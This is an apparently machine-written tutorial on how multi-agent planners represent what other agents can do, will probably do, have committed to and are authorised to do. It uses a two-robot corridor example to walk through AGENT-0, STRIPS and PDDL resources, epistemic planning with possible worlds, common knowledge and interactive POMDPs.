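# Representing what agents can do, are likely to do, and have committed to do in multi-agent planning

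## What is the difference between what an agent can do, will probably do and has committed to do?

Multi-agent planning is the branch of artificial intelligence and robotics that deals with choosing actions while other agents are choosing theirs. An agent here may be a robot, a vehicle or a program built on a language model. Because the result depends on every agent's choices, a planner needs some record of the others, which can include what they can do, will probably do, have committed to do and are authorised to do. A prediction is a probability distribution, or a set of plausible courses of action, that describes how the others will act. A commitment is a choice that binds an agent until a stated condition releases it. An authorisation is a declared permission to do a certain thing within stated limits, given by someone entitled to give it.

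Two robots, A and B, arrive at opposite ends of a corridor with room for only one. Each can Go or Wait. A knows from its logs that B waited at 70% of their earlier meetings. B has promised A that it will wait this time, until A has crossed or releases it from the promise. The site controller, which assigns right of way, has authorised A to use the corridor until 10:00.

### States, actions and possible worlds

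A state describes everything that matters to the plan at one moment: where the two robots are, what time it is, and how much charge they have left. An action is what one agent does in a state. A joint action consists of one action from each agent, and these actions together determine the next state. The corridor has four joint actions.

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | they collide | A crosses |
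| A waits | B crosses | nobody moves |

A strategy is a rule that says what an agent does in every situation it may meet, such as "Wait if there is a robot at the far end, otherwise go". An agent is able to bring about an outcome if it has a strategy that does so whatever the other agents do. By this definition, A is not able to cross the corridor, since the top row of the table contains a collision, but it is able to avoid a collision, because it can wait. A and B together are able to get A across, which is why alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a logic for such claims, attaches an ability to a group of agents.

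The other basic notion is the possible world, a complete way things might be given what an agent knows. *Logical Foundations*, a set of lecture slides for the textbook *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*, introduces it with a card player who holds the ace of spades. She lists every way the cards could have been dealt and rules out the deals that conflict with what she knows, such as those in which somebody else has the ace. The remaining deals are her possible worlds, and she believes whatever is true in all of them. If A cannot tell whether B's brakes work, they work in some of A's possible worlds but not in others, so A believes neither that they work nor that they don't. A probabilistic prediction also assigns a weight to each world.

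### Four answers about one robot

B can wait, which guarantees that nobody collides, or go, which guarantees that A does not get across safely.

B will probably wait. If the logs are a fair guide, the probability that it waits is 0.7, so A accepts a 30% chance of a collision if it enters based on the logs alone.

B has committed only to waiting. The controller's grant names only A, so if the site requires a grant to enter the corridor, B is not authorised to enter. B needs no authorisation to stay where it is.

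Commitment and authorisation both require B to stay out of the corridor, but they can end at different times, and different parties can end them. If A is still waiting at its end of the corridor at 10:01, A's grant has run out but B's promise has not, so B is still committed to staying out even though A may no longer enter. A can release B from its promise at any time, but it cannot extend its own grant.

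### Inferences that fail

Each of these steps looks natural, and the corridor has a counterexample to it.

- From able to likely: B can go at every meeting, and it has gone at three in ten.
- From likely to committed: B was already waiting 70% of the time before it promised anything.
- From committed to able: B promises to wait, and its brakes fail on the slope at the corridor's mouth.
- From authorised to able: A's grant is valid, and A still cannot guarantee a crossing, because B may go.
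- From able to authorised: the corridor has no gate, so B can drive in at 9:55 without any grant.

The missing gate in the last case gives B what engineers call technical access, meaning that the system will not stop the action. That is a fact about gates and software, and it leaves open whether anybody has granted B anything. (Whether current AI agents respect this difference is something researchers have begun to test.)

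An agent that will probably do something has not necessarily committed to doing it. Inferring commitment from likelihood is perhaps the most tempting mistake, because behaviour that has long been regular starts to feel owed. Suppose B had never promised anything, had waited twenty times in a row, and then drove in. A's forecast would have been wrong, and A's car might be damaged, but B would have broken no commitment.

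The word "cannot" can mean that an agent lacks an ability or that its existing commitments rule out a new one. *Agent-oriented programming* (Shoham, 1993) illustrates both meanings with Calvin, a welding robot in a car plant that has agreed to weld ten car bodies for Alfred. When Brenda asks Calvin to paint a car, it refuses because it does not know how. At 12:15 she asks it to commit to welding four more of her cars that day, and it replies that it cannot because six of Alfred's cars are still waiting. Calvin already knows how to weld, so Brenda needs to free up its time rather than have it taught a new skill. She asks Alfred to release Calvin, and when he says no, she has the plant's coordinating program order Calvin to take two of her cars first.

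Calvin also makes a plain forecast that day. At 9:15 it tells Alfred that it expects to be ready by about 10:00. It finishes at 9:55, and nobody complains. In a second scene of Shoham's, an airline clerk declines to book a passenger on two conflicting flights because the rules do not allow it. The passenger tells the clerk to ask for permission, and the clerk's supervisor refuses. The booking fails for lack of an authorisation that neither the clerk nor the passenger can grant.

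### What the answers rest on

A planner must work out at least some of the four answers from more basic records. It can store quantities of energy, space and time; what it and the other agents know, believe and prefer; and the declarations that various parties have made. The answers depend on these records in different ways.

An agent's resources and knowledge determine what it can do. B needs charge in its battery to back out of the corridor into a side bay, and it also needs to know that the bay is there. *Logical Foundations* illustrates the need for knowledge with a safe, which nobody can open at will without knowing the combination. It then gives an analysis of ability that Moore published in 1977, on which an agent can achieve something if there is a particular action that it knows will have that result. The agent has to know which action it is, because some sequence of digits would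 open the safe for any passer-by, including one who doesn't know the combination.

What B will probably do depends on its beliefs and preferences. For example, B goes when it believes the corridor is empty or when it is late with a delivery. If A learns that B's sensors have not detected A, it should consider B much more likely to go than the logged rate implies, even though B's abilities have not changed. A should assign probability zero to any action B cannot take, but may assign any probability, including zero, to an action B can take. A promise is also evidence of what B will do. Its strength depends on how often B keeps its promises, which A cannot work out from the 70% figure unless the logs separate meetings with a promise from meetings without one.

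Commitments and authorisations work differently, because they exist by declaration. B has committed to wait for A because B said it would, and A may use the corridor because the controller said so. Suppose the logs show that B waited at seven of ten meetings, and B then breaks its promise and drives in. The frequency of waiting falls from 70% to 7 in 11, or about 64%, and the planner should update its prediction to match. But it should leave the entry for the promise as it was and add a note that B broke it. Changing the promise to match what B did would delete the one record that shows something went wrong. Similarly, if B occupies the corridor until 9:59, A still has its authorisation during that time, even though it can't use it.

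### Plans, and then programs

The idea that an agent's commitments are separate from its beliefs and desires came into computer science largely from philosophy. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) treated intentions as elements of partial plans, which organise a person's activity over time and among other people. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent. It started from the premise that thinking takes time and the world changes in the meantime, so an agent that reconsiders all its options at every moment will always act on outdated assumptions. Adopting plans spares the agent this constant reconsideration. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting can think about how to get there, ignore options that would make her miss it, and base her other reasoning on the assumption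 that she will attend.

The design stores beliefs, desires and intentions separately. It also has a plan library of recipes, which describe what the agent believes would produce particular effects, and under what conditions. Bratman and his co-authors class these recipes with the agent's beliefs and keep them separate from the plans the agent has adopted. This gives a version of the distinction between "can" and "has committed to". For example, B may have a recipe for crossing the corridor at speed without planning to use it.

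The programming side came from Yoav Shoham, a computer scientist at Stanford, who by his own account coined the term "agent-oriented programming" in 1989. He proposed writing programs directly in terms of beliefs, commitments and capabilities. To answer the objection that these are fancy names for ordinary variables, his 1993 paper sets three conditions for using them. The programmer needs a precise theory of, for instance, belief; the component labelled a belief must obey that theory; and the theory must be of real use in designing or analyzing the machine. Shoham points out that if the labels were arbitrary, one could just as well swap "belief" and "commitment".

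Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling (2003) write in *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents* that many regard Shoham's AGENT-0 as the first agent programming language. It keeps three databases for each agent. The belief database holds dated facts. The commitment database holds actions, each paired with the agent to whom the commitment is owed. The capability database pairs each basic action with a condition under which the agent can perform it. At regular intervals, the program reads its messages, updates its beliefs and commitments, and carries out the commitments that are due. A decision is a commitment that an agent owes to itself. The agent may cancel it at will, but cannot cancel commitments to other agents.

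What ties the databases together is a condition that Shoham calls good faith. Write OBL(x, y, t, φ) for "at time t, agent x is committed to agent y that φ", Bel(x, t, φ) for "at time t, x believes φ", and ABLE(x, φ) for "x is capable of φ at the time φ refers to". The condition is then:

OBL(x, y, t, φ) → Bel(x, t, ABLE(x, φ) ∧ φ)

In words, an agent commits only to what it believes it can do and believes it will do. The converse does not hold, since an agent can expect the sun to rise tomorrow, in Shoham's example, without having decided on it. The second condition, that the agent believes it will act, is the one philosophers dispute. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, go further than Shoham and identify an intention with a belief that one will act. Alonso (2020), in *The Limits of Partial Doxasticism*, cites Bratman among those who offer counterexamples to the thesis that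 intention involves such a belief.

The other half requires only that the agent believe it has the ability, and that belief can be false. If B's brakes have failed and B has not noticed, the brakes still work in every world that B considers possible. B can therefore promise in good faith to wait even though it cannot keep the promise.

Once B does notice, the AGENT-0 interpreter goes through B's commitments, as it does after every change of belief, and deletes those whose conditions in the capability database no longer hold. Shoham recommends that B then tell whoever was counting on it, but the language does not enforce this, so B's promise can disappear from B's database while A's plan still depends on it. I think this is the scheme's most awkward feature for a planner in A's position, and it follows from treating a commitment as part of the debtor's mental state.

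The separation between the databases is not complete either. One of Shoham's sample entries lists a robot as capable of rotating its wheelbase provided it has no commitment to service the wheelbase at that time. The condition stops the robot from taking on two incompatible jobs by recording a clash of commitments as a lack of capability, much as Calvin's "cannot" did at 12:15. Capability in this sense is also narrower than ability as defined above. It covers basic actions that the agent can execute itself, such as driving forward. The entry for driving forward does not specify whether B will reach the other end if A drives forward as well.

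AGENT-0 has no proper way to represent two of the four facts about the corridor. An agent either believes something or does not, so A could not store the 70%. Shoham lists degrees of belief among the extensions still to be made. AGENT-0 also has no database for authorisations. When Shoham turns the airline scene into a working program, he leaves out the supervisor and makes the ban on double bookings another condition in the clerk's rule for accepting requests.

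## How does a planner record physical resources and the actions they allow?

Most planning systems store the physical situation as a list of facts and describe each action by the changes it makes to that list. Such a description is an operator, and its usual form comes from STRIPS, a planning model that Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971. An operator a has preconditions pre(a), add effects add(a) and delete effects del(a), each of them a set of facts. Torreño, Onaindia and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Planning*, a survey of the field, give the rule for applying it. An agent can execute a in state S only if S contains every fact in pre(a), and the next state is

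S′ = (S \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

To apply an operator, the planner removes the facts that the operator deletes and inserts the facts that it adds. Suppose robot A is at the west end of the corridor and robot B is at the east end. A's operator for entering the corridor has two preconditions, that A is at the west end and that the corridor is free. The operator deletes both facts and adds the fact that A is inside. Facts the operator doesn't mention stay the same, so B is still at the east end.

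### Private and public facts

Brafman and Domshlak (2008), in *From One to Many*, extended STRIPS to several agents with one small change. Their model, MA-STRIPS, gives each agent its own set of actions, the ones it can perform. The agents share a single goal, and a solution is a plan that reaches it from the initial state. A solution therefore proves that all the agents together can reach the goal, but not that any of them could do so if the others refused to do their parts.

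Dividing the actions among agents also divides the facts into private and public ones. A fact is private to an agent if no other agent's actions require, add or delete it. Otherwise it is public. In Brafman and Domshlak's delivery example, a truck's position is private to that truck, while a package's position is public wherever more than one vehicle can load or unload it. In the corridor example, A's position and battery level are private to A, and the fact that the corridor is free is public. An action is private if it involves only private facts, like a detour A makes on its own side of the building. Entering the corridor is a public action.

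This split reduces the computation needed for planning. The planner first chooses which public actions each agent takes and when, checking that some agent makes each public precondition true in time and that no agent makes it false before it is used. Each agent then fills the gaps with private actions. For instance, if B is to enter at step 3, A must have left by step 2, and B can decide for itself how to get ready in the meantime. Brafman and Domshlak prove that planning time grows polynomially with the number of agents, and exponentially only with the number of public actions per agent and how entangled the agents' dependencies are. They call the chosen public actions commitments, but the search may revise them, and no agent is obliged to another to carry them out.

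Privacy also changes what other agents think an agent can do. *Partial Disclosure of Private Dependencies in Privacy Preserving Planning* (2021) explains that other agents see only the public projection of a public action, which is the action without its private preconditions and effects. The projection of A's entry into the corridor keeps only the precondition that the corridor is free and the effect that it is no longer free. B's copy of the problem therefore allows A to enter whenever the corridor is free, even if A can't because its battery is flat.

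MA-PDDL is a file format for this model. It extends PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, the common language for planning problems since 1998. In *Competition of Distributed and Multiagent Planners (CoDMAP)*, Štolba, Komenda and Kovacs (2016) describe how they added privacy to a 2012 version of MA-PDDL for a 2015 contest. A modeller can write one file for the whole problem or separate files that give each agent only its own view, and can mark facts as private in either case.

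Declaring which facts are private is more flexible than deriving this from the actions. In an example from Torreño and colleagues, two haulage firms deliver raw material to a factory. Only the factory has an action that finishes the product, so the MA-STRIPS rule would make the fact that the product is finished private to the factory. The MA-PDDL file declares that fact public so that the firms learn when the goal has been reached, and it keeps each firm's road network private because the two might be competitors.

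### Used up, or occupied and released

In *Formalizing Resources for Planning*, Bedrax-Weiss, McGann and Ramakrishnan call a resource consumable if activities reduce it and nothing in the system restores it. A's battery is consumable unless the system includes a charger, which makes it replenishable. The corridor is reusable because every use is paired with a release. It has a capacity of one and is exclusive, meaning that only one activity can have it at a time. An exclusive resource can be unavailable without being full. For example, a party of six at a restaurant table for ten makes the other four seats unavailable.

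Plain STRIPS can represent a quantity only as a set of labelled levels. Fox and Long (2011), in *PDDL2.1*, give the example of a vehicle whose tank is full, half full or empty, with extra facts that list which level follows which. Their extension, built for the 2002 planning competition, attaches numbers to objects. A precondition can compare two numerical expressions, and an effect can assign, increase or decrease a value. An action cannot take a number as an argument, so a modeller cannot write a general action such as "fly at altitude h". Fox and Long accept that limit because it keeps the number of possible actions finite.

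### The battery calculation

A has 5 units of charge and a crossing costs 3. With a number called room for the free places in the corridor, the operators in the PDDL2.1 style are:

```
(:action enter
  :parameters (?r - robot ?from ?to - end)
  :precondition (and (at ?r ?from) (opposite ?from ?to)
                     (>= (room corridor) 1)
                     (>= (charge ?r) 3))
  :effect (and (not (at ?r ?from)) (inside ?r ?to)
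               (decrease (room corridor) 1)
               (decrease (charge ?r) 3)))

(:action leave
  :parameters (?r - robot ?to - end)
  :precondition (inside ?r ?to)
  :effect (and (not (inside ?r ?to)) (at ?r ?to)
               (increase (room corridor) 1)))
```

The state then changes as follows, provided B stays where it is.

| Step | A's position | Room | A's charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | west end | 1 | 5 |
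| A enters | inside, heading east | 0 | 2 |
| A leaves | east end | 1 | 2 |
| A tries to enter again | east end | 1 | 2, but entry needs 3 |

A can cross the corridor once but cannot return. The corridor is still free, but A has too little charge left. A round trip takes 6 units, one more than A had at the start.

It also matters when the operator deducts the charge. Bedrax-Weiss and colleagues give a PDDL2.1 flight operator that checks the fuel level at take-off but doesn't subtract the fuel used until landing. If A's operator worked that way, the record would show 5 units throughout the crossing, and a planner could schedule another 3-unit job during it. Both checks would pass, and the battery would end at −1. A declared lower limit of zero would let a planner detect the mistake, but PDDL2.1 treats charge like any other number. Bedrax-Weiss and colleagues prefer to declare resources explicitly,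 with limits on their level, how fast it changes, and how many activities can use them at once.

### Two entries at once

The test for room does not by itself prevent two robots from being in the corridor at once. If A and B enter at the same instant, each passes the test because one place is free, and room drops to −1. The planner therefore also needs a rule about simultaneous actions. A common rule forbids two actions from running together if either changes something the other depends on, so A and B cannot enter at the same instant.

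That rule can be too permissive elsewhere. The 2011 commentary *PDDL 2.1: Representation vs. Computation* considers moving one block from b to c while another goes from e to f. The moves don't interfere, so the rule allows them to happen at the same time. But they can't if there is only one arm to carry the blocks, and neither operator records this limit. Listing the arm as a resource with a capacity of one would record it. Alternatively, in the 2012 version of MA-PDDL, an action's precondition can refer to what other agents are doing at that moment, so a modeller can require that a second robot lift the table too, or that no other robot be entering the corridor.

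The two numerical tests in the enter operator also differ in a more basic way. The charge test describes a physical limit, because with 2 units A would stop halfway. The room test describes when it is safe to enter, since a robot can physically drive into an occupied corridor and hit whatever is there. Treating the two tests alike does no harm in MA-STRIPS, where every agent follows the joint plan. But if B makes its own choices, a planner that relies on the room test will treat a collision as impossible when it is only undesirable.

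### Ability within a budget

When B chooses its own actions, it is useful to ask what a group of agents can guarantee. In ATL, ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩φ means that A and B together have a strategy that guarantees φ. Resource-bounded versions of ATL add a budget, and the formula is true only if at least one such strategy stays within it.

Suppose A has 5 units of charge, B has plenty, and waiting uses none. A and B together can guarantee that A gets across, but not that it gets across and back. A alone cannot guarantee even one crossing, however much charge it has. In *A Logic of Inability*, Wang (2026) studies what groups cannot ensure in a single round of choices, and connects the inability of the group of all agents with outright impossibility. The return trip on 5 units is a failure of that kind over several rounds, so no cooperation from B would help. The single crossing is possible, but A needs B's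 cooperation to guarantee it.

A program can check such formulas easily if charge only ever goes down. If A starts with 5 units and each action uses a whole number of them, there are six possible levels, so the program can go through every combination of state and remaining charge. If A can recharge, there are more combinations, but still finitely many unless its battery has no maximum. Even without a maximum, checking can remain decidable, for example in versions that limit only the group's own resource use, give it a fresh allowance for each question and always let agents idle without using resources.

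Checking becomes undecidable in more general logics where actions can produce resources without limit and opponents' resources also count. The corridor example helps explain why. If B must also use 3 units to enter, A can guarantee a crossing exactly when B has less than 3. A formula about A's ability can then be used to test whether B's supply has run out. Two counters that can grow without limit and be tested for zero can imitate any computer program, and no procedure can decide for every program whether it will halt. Real batteries have a maximum charge, so a robot planner can avoid the problem by specifying that maximum.

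### Where planners put an agent's limits

Besides charge and operators, a planning model can use an agent's knowledge or the signals it receives to represent what the agent cannot do. *Collective Counterfactual Planning* (Amornbunchornvej, 2026) compares three traditions on this point. MA-STRIPS and its successors limit an agent by the operators it owns. Epistemic planning limits an agent by its knowledge, meaning which situations it can tell apart. Planning under partial observability limits an agent by the signals it receives.

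Suppose B fails to back into the side bay when A needs it to. B may have no operator for reversing, its map may not show the bay, or its rear sensor may be broken, so it cannot detect whether the bay is empty. An engineer who records all three as "B cannot reverse" will not know whether to change the gearbox, the map or the sensor.

Amornbunchornvej adds representation as a fourth place. In his model the task is a space with several dimensions, and each agent perceives only a projection of it onto the dimensions it can represent. If B's map has no heights, B cannot store the content of a message that the corridor slopes. So if a goal depends on a dimension that no agent represents, the team may reach the goal, but nobody can certify that it has. The paper supports this with proofs and a machine-checked example of two truthful agents with a shared goal. It does not measure how often real teams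 fail for this reason, and Amornbunchornvej grants that the older frameworks can also model persistent failure.

His model also gives every action a required coalition, the set of agents who must take part in it. The set doesn't show whether an agent is required for physical or institutional reasons. If A needs a colleague to hold a door and the site controller to approve the trip, the coalition includes both. A planner would treat the controller's missing approval like the colleague's absence, although A could physically make the trip without the approval.

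### What the state leaves out

A rule can be recorded as a physical property in much the same way. Bedrax-Weiss and colleagues give the example of a fuel tank with a time window from 9 to 17, and explain that fuel can be drawn only during normal working hours. That sounds more like a rule of the depot than a property of the tank. Someone who copied this method might close the corridor at 10:00 because A's authorisation ends then, which would shut out every other robot.

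*PDDL*, the manual for the original language, limits the language to describing the physics of a domain. Fox and Long kept this principle and take it to exclude hints about how to search for a plan. Taken literally, it also excludes beliefs and permissions, unless a modeller adds facts for them. After A crosses, the state records that the corridor is free, but not that B, which has a faulty sensor, believes A is still inside. If A finds a charger at the east end and is ready to return at 10:05, every precondition of the enter operator holds, even though A's authorisation expired at 10:00.

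## How does a planner record what other participants believe?

A list of physical facts can't record B's mistaken belief that A is still in the corridor. This omission matters even when there is only one agent. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) describes a father who has to collect a birthday present from one of two post offices but doesn't know which. Suppose he tries the first, finds nothing and goes home. The physical facts are the same as before he left, but he now knows that the present is at the second office, so his best next step has changed. Epistemic planning records such knowledge in its states. Its goals can also be about knowledge, such as the father's goal that his daughter doesn't find out about the present.

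### Worlds and links

An epistemic state consists of a set of possible worlds, a set of links for each agent, and a marker on the actual world. Each world has its own complete list of physical facts. A link for agent B from world w to world v means that B considers v possible when w is actual. Logicians call this structure a pointed Kripke model. The physical record is the list of facts in the actual world.

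The rule for belief is the card player's, put in terms of links:

At w, agent i believes φ if and only if φ is true at every world to which i has a link from w.

The same links can represent nested beliefs. To check whether A believes that B believes φ, the planner follows A's links from the actual world, then B's links from each world it reaches, and checks that φ is true in all the worlds B's links lead to.

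Knowledge and belief differ in the conditions they place on the links. *Logic Programming for Finding Models in the Logics of Knowledge* (Baral, Gelfond and colleagues, 2010) gives the usual systems. In S5, the system for knowledge, every world has a link to itself, so an agent always considers the actual world possible and cannot know something false. KD45, which is common for belief, requires only that an agent consider at least one world possible, so its beliefs can be false but cannot contradict each other.

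### Who observes the action

An action can change these links as well as the facts, and its effect on the links depends on who notices it. Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani call mA* the most widely accepted comprehensive language for describing such actions (*Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, 2025). Baral, Gelfond and colleagues set out its rules under the name mA+ (*An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains*, 2015). A modeller writes what each action does and, separately, who observes it and under what conditions. A full observer notices the action and its result, a partial observer notices only that it happened, and an oblivious agent notices nothing. Agents are oblivious by default (*Modelling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning in ASP*, 2020).

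Driving into the corridor is an action that changes the world. The planner updates the state as follows:

1. It copies every world in which the action is possible and changes the facts in the copies.
2. It gives full observers the same links among the copies that they had among the originals.
3. It keeps the original worlds for the oblivious agents, whose links lead from each copy back to the originals they considered possible before.
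4. It marks the copy of the actual world as the new actual world.

Looking into the side bay is a sensing action, which changes no physical facts. Suppose neither robot knows whether the bay is empty, and A watches B turn its camera towards the bay. There are two worlds, one where the bay is empty and one where it is occupied, and both robots have links between the two. The planner copies both worlds and deletes B's links between the copies, because the copies differ on whether the bay is empty, but it keeps A's links. B now knows whether the bay is empty, and A, a partial observer, knows only that B knows. If a third robot noticed nothing, its links would lead from the copies back to the original worlds.

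If B then announces over the radio that the bay is empty, the planner follows the same procedure, using the announced statement instead of a sensed fact. It removes full observers' links between worlds where the statement is true and worlds where it is false. A robot that hears B transmitting but can't decode the message is a partial observer, and learns only that the full observers now know whether the bay is empty. The language assumes that announcements are true and that listeners believe them.

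Baral and colleagues prove that, for all three types of action, an oblivious agent's beliefs do not change. The conditions for observing an action are facts that actions can change, so one step of a plan can affect who observes the next. In their main example, an agent wants to learn which way up a coin lies in a locked box, let a friend know that she has learned it, and keep this from a third person. She distracts the third person, signals to her friend to look at the box, opens it and peeks. Her friend then knows that she knows how the coin lies, and the third person still believes that nobody does.

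### The message that B misses

A is at the west end, the corridor is free, and both robots know this. This state has a single world, w. A drives in and announces by radio that it is entering. B cannot see the west end, so it can only learn that A has entered from the message. For now, we set aside B's promise and A's authorisation, and assume that B goes when it believes the corridor is free and waits when it believes the corridor is occupied.

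mA+ can represent the entry and the announcement as one action that B observes if its radio works. If B misses the message, B's link leads from the new world, where A is inside, back to w, where the corridor is free. But mA+ also assumes that observers know who is oblivious, so A would know that B missed the message, though A wouldn't learn this from a real radio.

Dynamic epistemic logic (DEL) can represent A's uncertainty because it describes an action in the same way as a state. An action model contains several events, which are the different things that may have happened, and each agent has links between events just as it has links between worlds. Each event e also has a precondition and effects. Three events are enough for the corridor:

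- heard: A enters and B receives the message.
- missed: A enters and B does not receive the message.
- nothing: A stays where it is.

A can't tell heard from missed, so it has links between them in both directions. If missed is what happened, B believes that nothing happened. The new state is the product update of the old state with the action model:

- Worlds: every pair (w, e) such that w satisfies the precondition of e.
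- Links: agent i has a link from (w, e) to (w′, e′) if it has one from w to w′ and one from e to e′.
- Facts of (w, e): the facts of w, changed by the effects of e under the STRIPS rule.

Since there was only one world before, the table names each new world after its event.

| World | Physical record | A considers possible | B considers possible | B's best action, given its beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
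| w (before) | A at west end, corridor free | w | w | Go |
| heard | A inside, corridor occupied | heard, missed | heard | Wait |
| missed | A inside, corridor occupied | heard, missed | nothing | Go |
| nothing | A at west end, corridor free | nothing | nothing | Go |

The physical record is the same in the heard and missed cases, including A's 2 remaining units of charge. A planner that stores only this record must predict the same action from B in both cases, and will be wrong in one of them. A has the full epistemic state and still can't tell which action to expect, but it knows that B's action depends on whether the message arrived.

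B's link from missed to nothing runs only one way because B's belief is false. A one-way link like this can represent a false belief about anything, including what an agent has been authorised to do.

B's false belief is hard to correct afterwards. Suppose A radios again to say that it is inside, and this time B hears. B considered only one world possible, and in that world A is outside. The message rules that world out, so B has no possible worlds left and, by the definition above, believes everything, including contradictions. Baral and colleagues therefore exclude announcements and sensing in states where an observer has a false belief about the fact in question.

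A modeller can avoid this problem by having B allow for lost messages from the start. B then has links from each of the worlds *missed* and *nothing* to both of them, so it is unsure whether A has entered, and a second message resolves the uncertainty. But the links no longer determine what B should do in the meantime, because that depends on how likely B thinks it is that a message was lost.

### Acknowledgements and common knowledge

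Suppose the message did arrive. Both robots know that A is inside, but A doesn't know that B knows. B could send an acknowledgement, but it could also get lost, so B won't know whether A received it. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* explains that each further pair of acknowledgements adds one more level of "A knows that B knows", and the robots never reach common knowledge this way.

A fact is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. This means the fact must be true at every world that can be reached by following any number of agents' links in any order. In the table, A's link leads from the world *heard* to the world *missed*, and B's link leads from *missed* to *nothing*, where A is still outside, so A's entry is not common knowledge.

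Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, study the problem of two generals who must attack at the same time but whose messengers may not get through. They prove that in any correct plan, the generals attack only when it is common knowledge that they are attacking. Each general acts only on his clock and what he has seen and received. If he attacks, he would therefore also attack in any other situation that looks the same to him, and because the plan is correct, the other general would be attacking there too. So whenever both attack, both know it. This is true in every situation the plan allows, so both also know that both know it, and so on without limit.

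When communication is not guaranteed, it is always possible that no more messages will arrive, and an agent that receives nothing cannot rule out that all its own messages were lost. *Common knowledge revisited* summarises the result that nothing can become common knowledge in such a system unless it would also be common knowledge without any communication. Generals who won't attack without a message can therefore never attack.

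A and B would face this problem if they had to enter the corridor at the same moment, for instance while carrying a long beam together. Taking turns requires less, because if B always waits until it hears that A has left, a lost message delays B but doesn't cause a collision.

### Why the search may never end

With n physical facts that are each true or false, there are at most 2ⁿ physical states. The number of epistemic states has no such limit, because many worlds can share the same facts and differ only in their links, and each action can add more worlds. Bolander and Andersen proved in 2011 that whether a plan exists is undecidable in general for epistemic planning in DEL.

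*An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) shows that the problem remains undecidable even when actions change no physical facts and their preconditions can refer to an agent's beliefs about the facts but not to its beliefs about beliefs. The proof uses a puzzle in which each tile has one string of 0s and 1s on its top half and another on its bottom half. The question is whether some row of tiles, with repeats allowed, reads the same along the top and the bottom, and no procedure can answer this for every set of tiles.

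Achilleos turns the two strings into two chains of worlds. Some actions add a tile by lengthening the chains, and others remove the last symbol from both chains if the symbols match. A plan exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. For two or more agents, the result holds under any choice of the standard axioms for knowledge or belief. Planning is decidable if neither the preconditions nor the effects of actions involve beliefs, but then A couldn't have an action that requires it to believe B has heard.

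Recording beliefs can take a lot of computation even in small cases. In 2010, Baral and colleagues tried a puzzle in which one agent knows the sum of two numbers and another knows their product. The sum is at most 100, which gives 2,352 possible worlds. After two hours, their first program had not found a starting state that fitted the puzzle's opening remarks, largely because it worked out every combination in advance. They then turned to Prolog, a logic programming language, which let them build parts of the structure of possible worlds only when needed.

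### Ways round the cost

One remedy is to limit the depth of beliefs about beliefs. *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (2024) limits how deeply the planning agent can reason and simplifies its states to match. With a depth limit of two, agent A can consider what agent B believes about A's beliefs, but it can't reason any deeper.

*A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (Burigana, Felli and colleagues, 2023) adds an axiom called commutativity, under which, if B knows that A knows something, then A knows that B knows it. The axiom makes planning decidable, but it excludes the corridor example, because when the message arrives, B knows that A knows it is inside, but A doesn't know that B knows.

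Another option is to translate beliefs into ordinary facts, so that a classical planner can handle them. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for embodied agents, has a task in which a bowl must be on a table, a cabinet must be open, and agent 0 must know that agent 1 knows about the bowl. The compiler creates a separate fact for each piece of knowledge, including one for "agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows". Agent 1 may send two messages, so the compiler gives the planner two copies of the messaging operator. The planner treats the knowledge facts like any others, so it can draw only those conclusions from them that the compiler has written into an operator.

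Translation can also leave more work to the modeller. *E-PDDL* (2021) contrasts the input language of RP-MEP, a planner that uses translation, with a language related to mA* that derives all changes of belief from the type of action and who observes it.

A perspective-based planner keeps the sequence of physical states and a rule for what each agent can see in each state, and works out beliefs from these when it needs them instead of storing them. In Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky's 2023 version, an agent keeps believing what it last saw until it sees otherwise. If B last saw the corridor free, the planner infers that B still believes it is free. For nested beliefs, such as what A believes B believes, it works out what B sees within what A sees.

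### Learned guidance, and a newer planner

A planner can also search the same space in a better order. Briglia and colleagues trained a graph neural network to take a state and the goal and estimate how many actions away the goal is. This kind of network suits epistemic states because they are already graphs, with worlds as nodes and links as labelled edges. To produce training data, the planner explored example problems to a limited depth and labelled each state with its distance from the nearest goal it had found. During planning, the planner expands the state with the lowest sum of estimated distance and steps already taken. It solved 75 of 79 problems this way, but only 49 when it ranked states by estimated distance alone.

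Briglia and colleagues tested the method on 66 problems that the networks had not seen, using a separate network for each type of problem, and compared it with breadth-first search, which uses no estimates. The learned method typically expanded 64 states, compared with 242 for breadth-first search. But it solved 59 problems, two fewer than breadth-first search, and took slightly longer, at about 1,000 milliseconds compared with 920. They attribute the slowness to their implementation, which evaluates states one at a time, and call the work a proof of concept. I think the drop in expanded states is good evidence that the network has learned something useful about epistemic states, but the method doesn't yet have a practical advantage over breadth-first search.

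A single network trained on two types of problem had a smaller advantage over breadth-first search across the benchmarks, with 288 states against 389, and solved the same number of problems. In a comparison with four hand-designed heuristics, it solved 64 of 75 problems, while the best heuristic solved 62.

*Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026) describes a newer planner that stores established facts separately from beliefs and gives each belief an uncertainty value between 0 and 1. These beliefs are the planner's own, so A could use it to record its doubts about whether the corridor is free, but it has no separate record of what B believes.

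### Probabilities over the other agent's model

The links in an epistemic state show that A considers both heard and missed possible, but not how likely each one is. Interactive POMDPs, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005, add probabilities. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models one agent that cannot see the full state. The agent assigns a probability to each state, updates these probabilities as it makes observations, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In an interactive POMDP, the agent assigns probabilities to combinations of a physical state and a model of the other agent. A's model of B can include B's probabilities, what B can observe and what B wants, so A can calculate what B would do.

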